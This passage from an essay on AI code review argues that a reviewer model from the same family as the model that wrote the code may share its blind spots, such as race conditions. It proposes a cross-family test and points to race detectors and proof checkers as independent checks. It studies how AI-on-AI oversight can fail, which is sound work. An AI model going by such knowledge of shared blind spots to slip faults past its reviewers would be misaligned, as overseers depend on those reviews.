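Models increasingly write the changes they review. Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Wang and colleagues say in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or withdrawn changes.

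That target is reasonable for faults that show up quickly but poor for races, which can go unnoticed for years, so races could accumulate while the number of incidents stayed flat.

A reviewer from the same model family may also miss the same kinds of faults as the model that wrote the code. If a model fixes every fault it detects while writing, the faults left in its code are the ones it missed, just as Sashiko's sample contains only bugs that human reviewers had missed. If the reviewing model tends to miss the same things, its recall will be lower on this code than on code by other authors, although a second run can still help.

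None of the studies described here measured this effect. A direct test would have two model families each write a set of changes and then review both sets. If each had lower recall on its own code, that would be evidence of shared blind spots.

Using a reviewer from a different model family than the one that wrote the code is an easy precaution, but it may help less than people expect. Jin and Chen found the same four main reasons for wrong rejections in all five of their models, and the models in Hu and colleagues' study shared many of their false alarms. Race detectors and proof checkers work differently from any language model, so they are less likely to make the same errors as the model that wrote the code.
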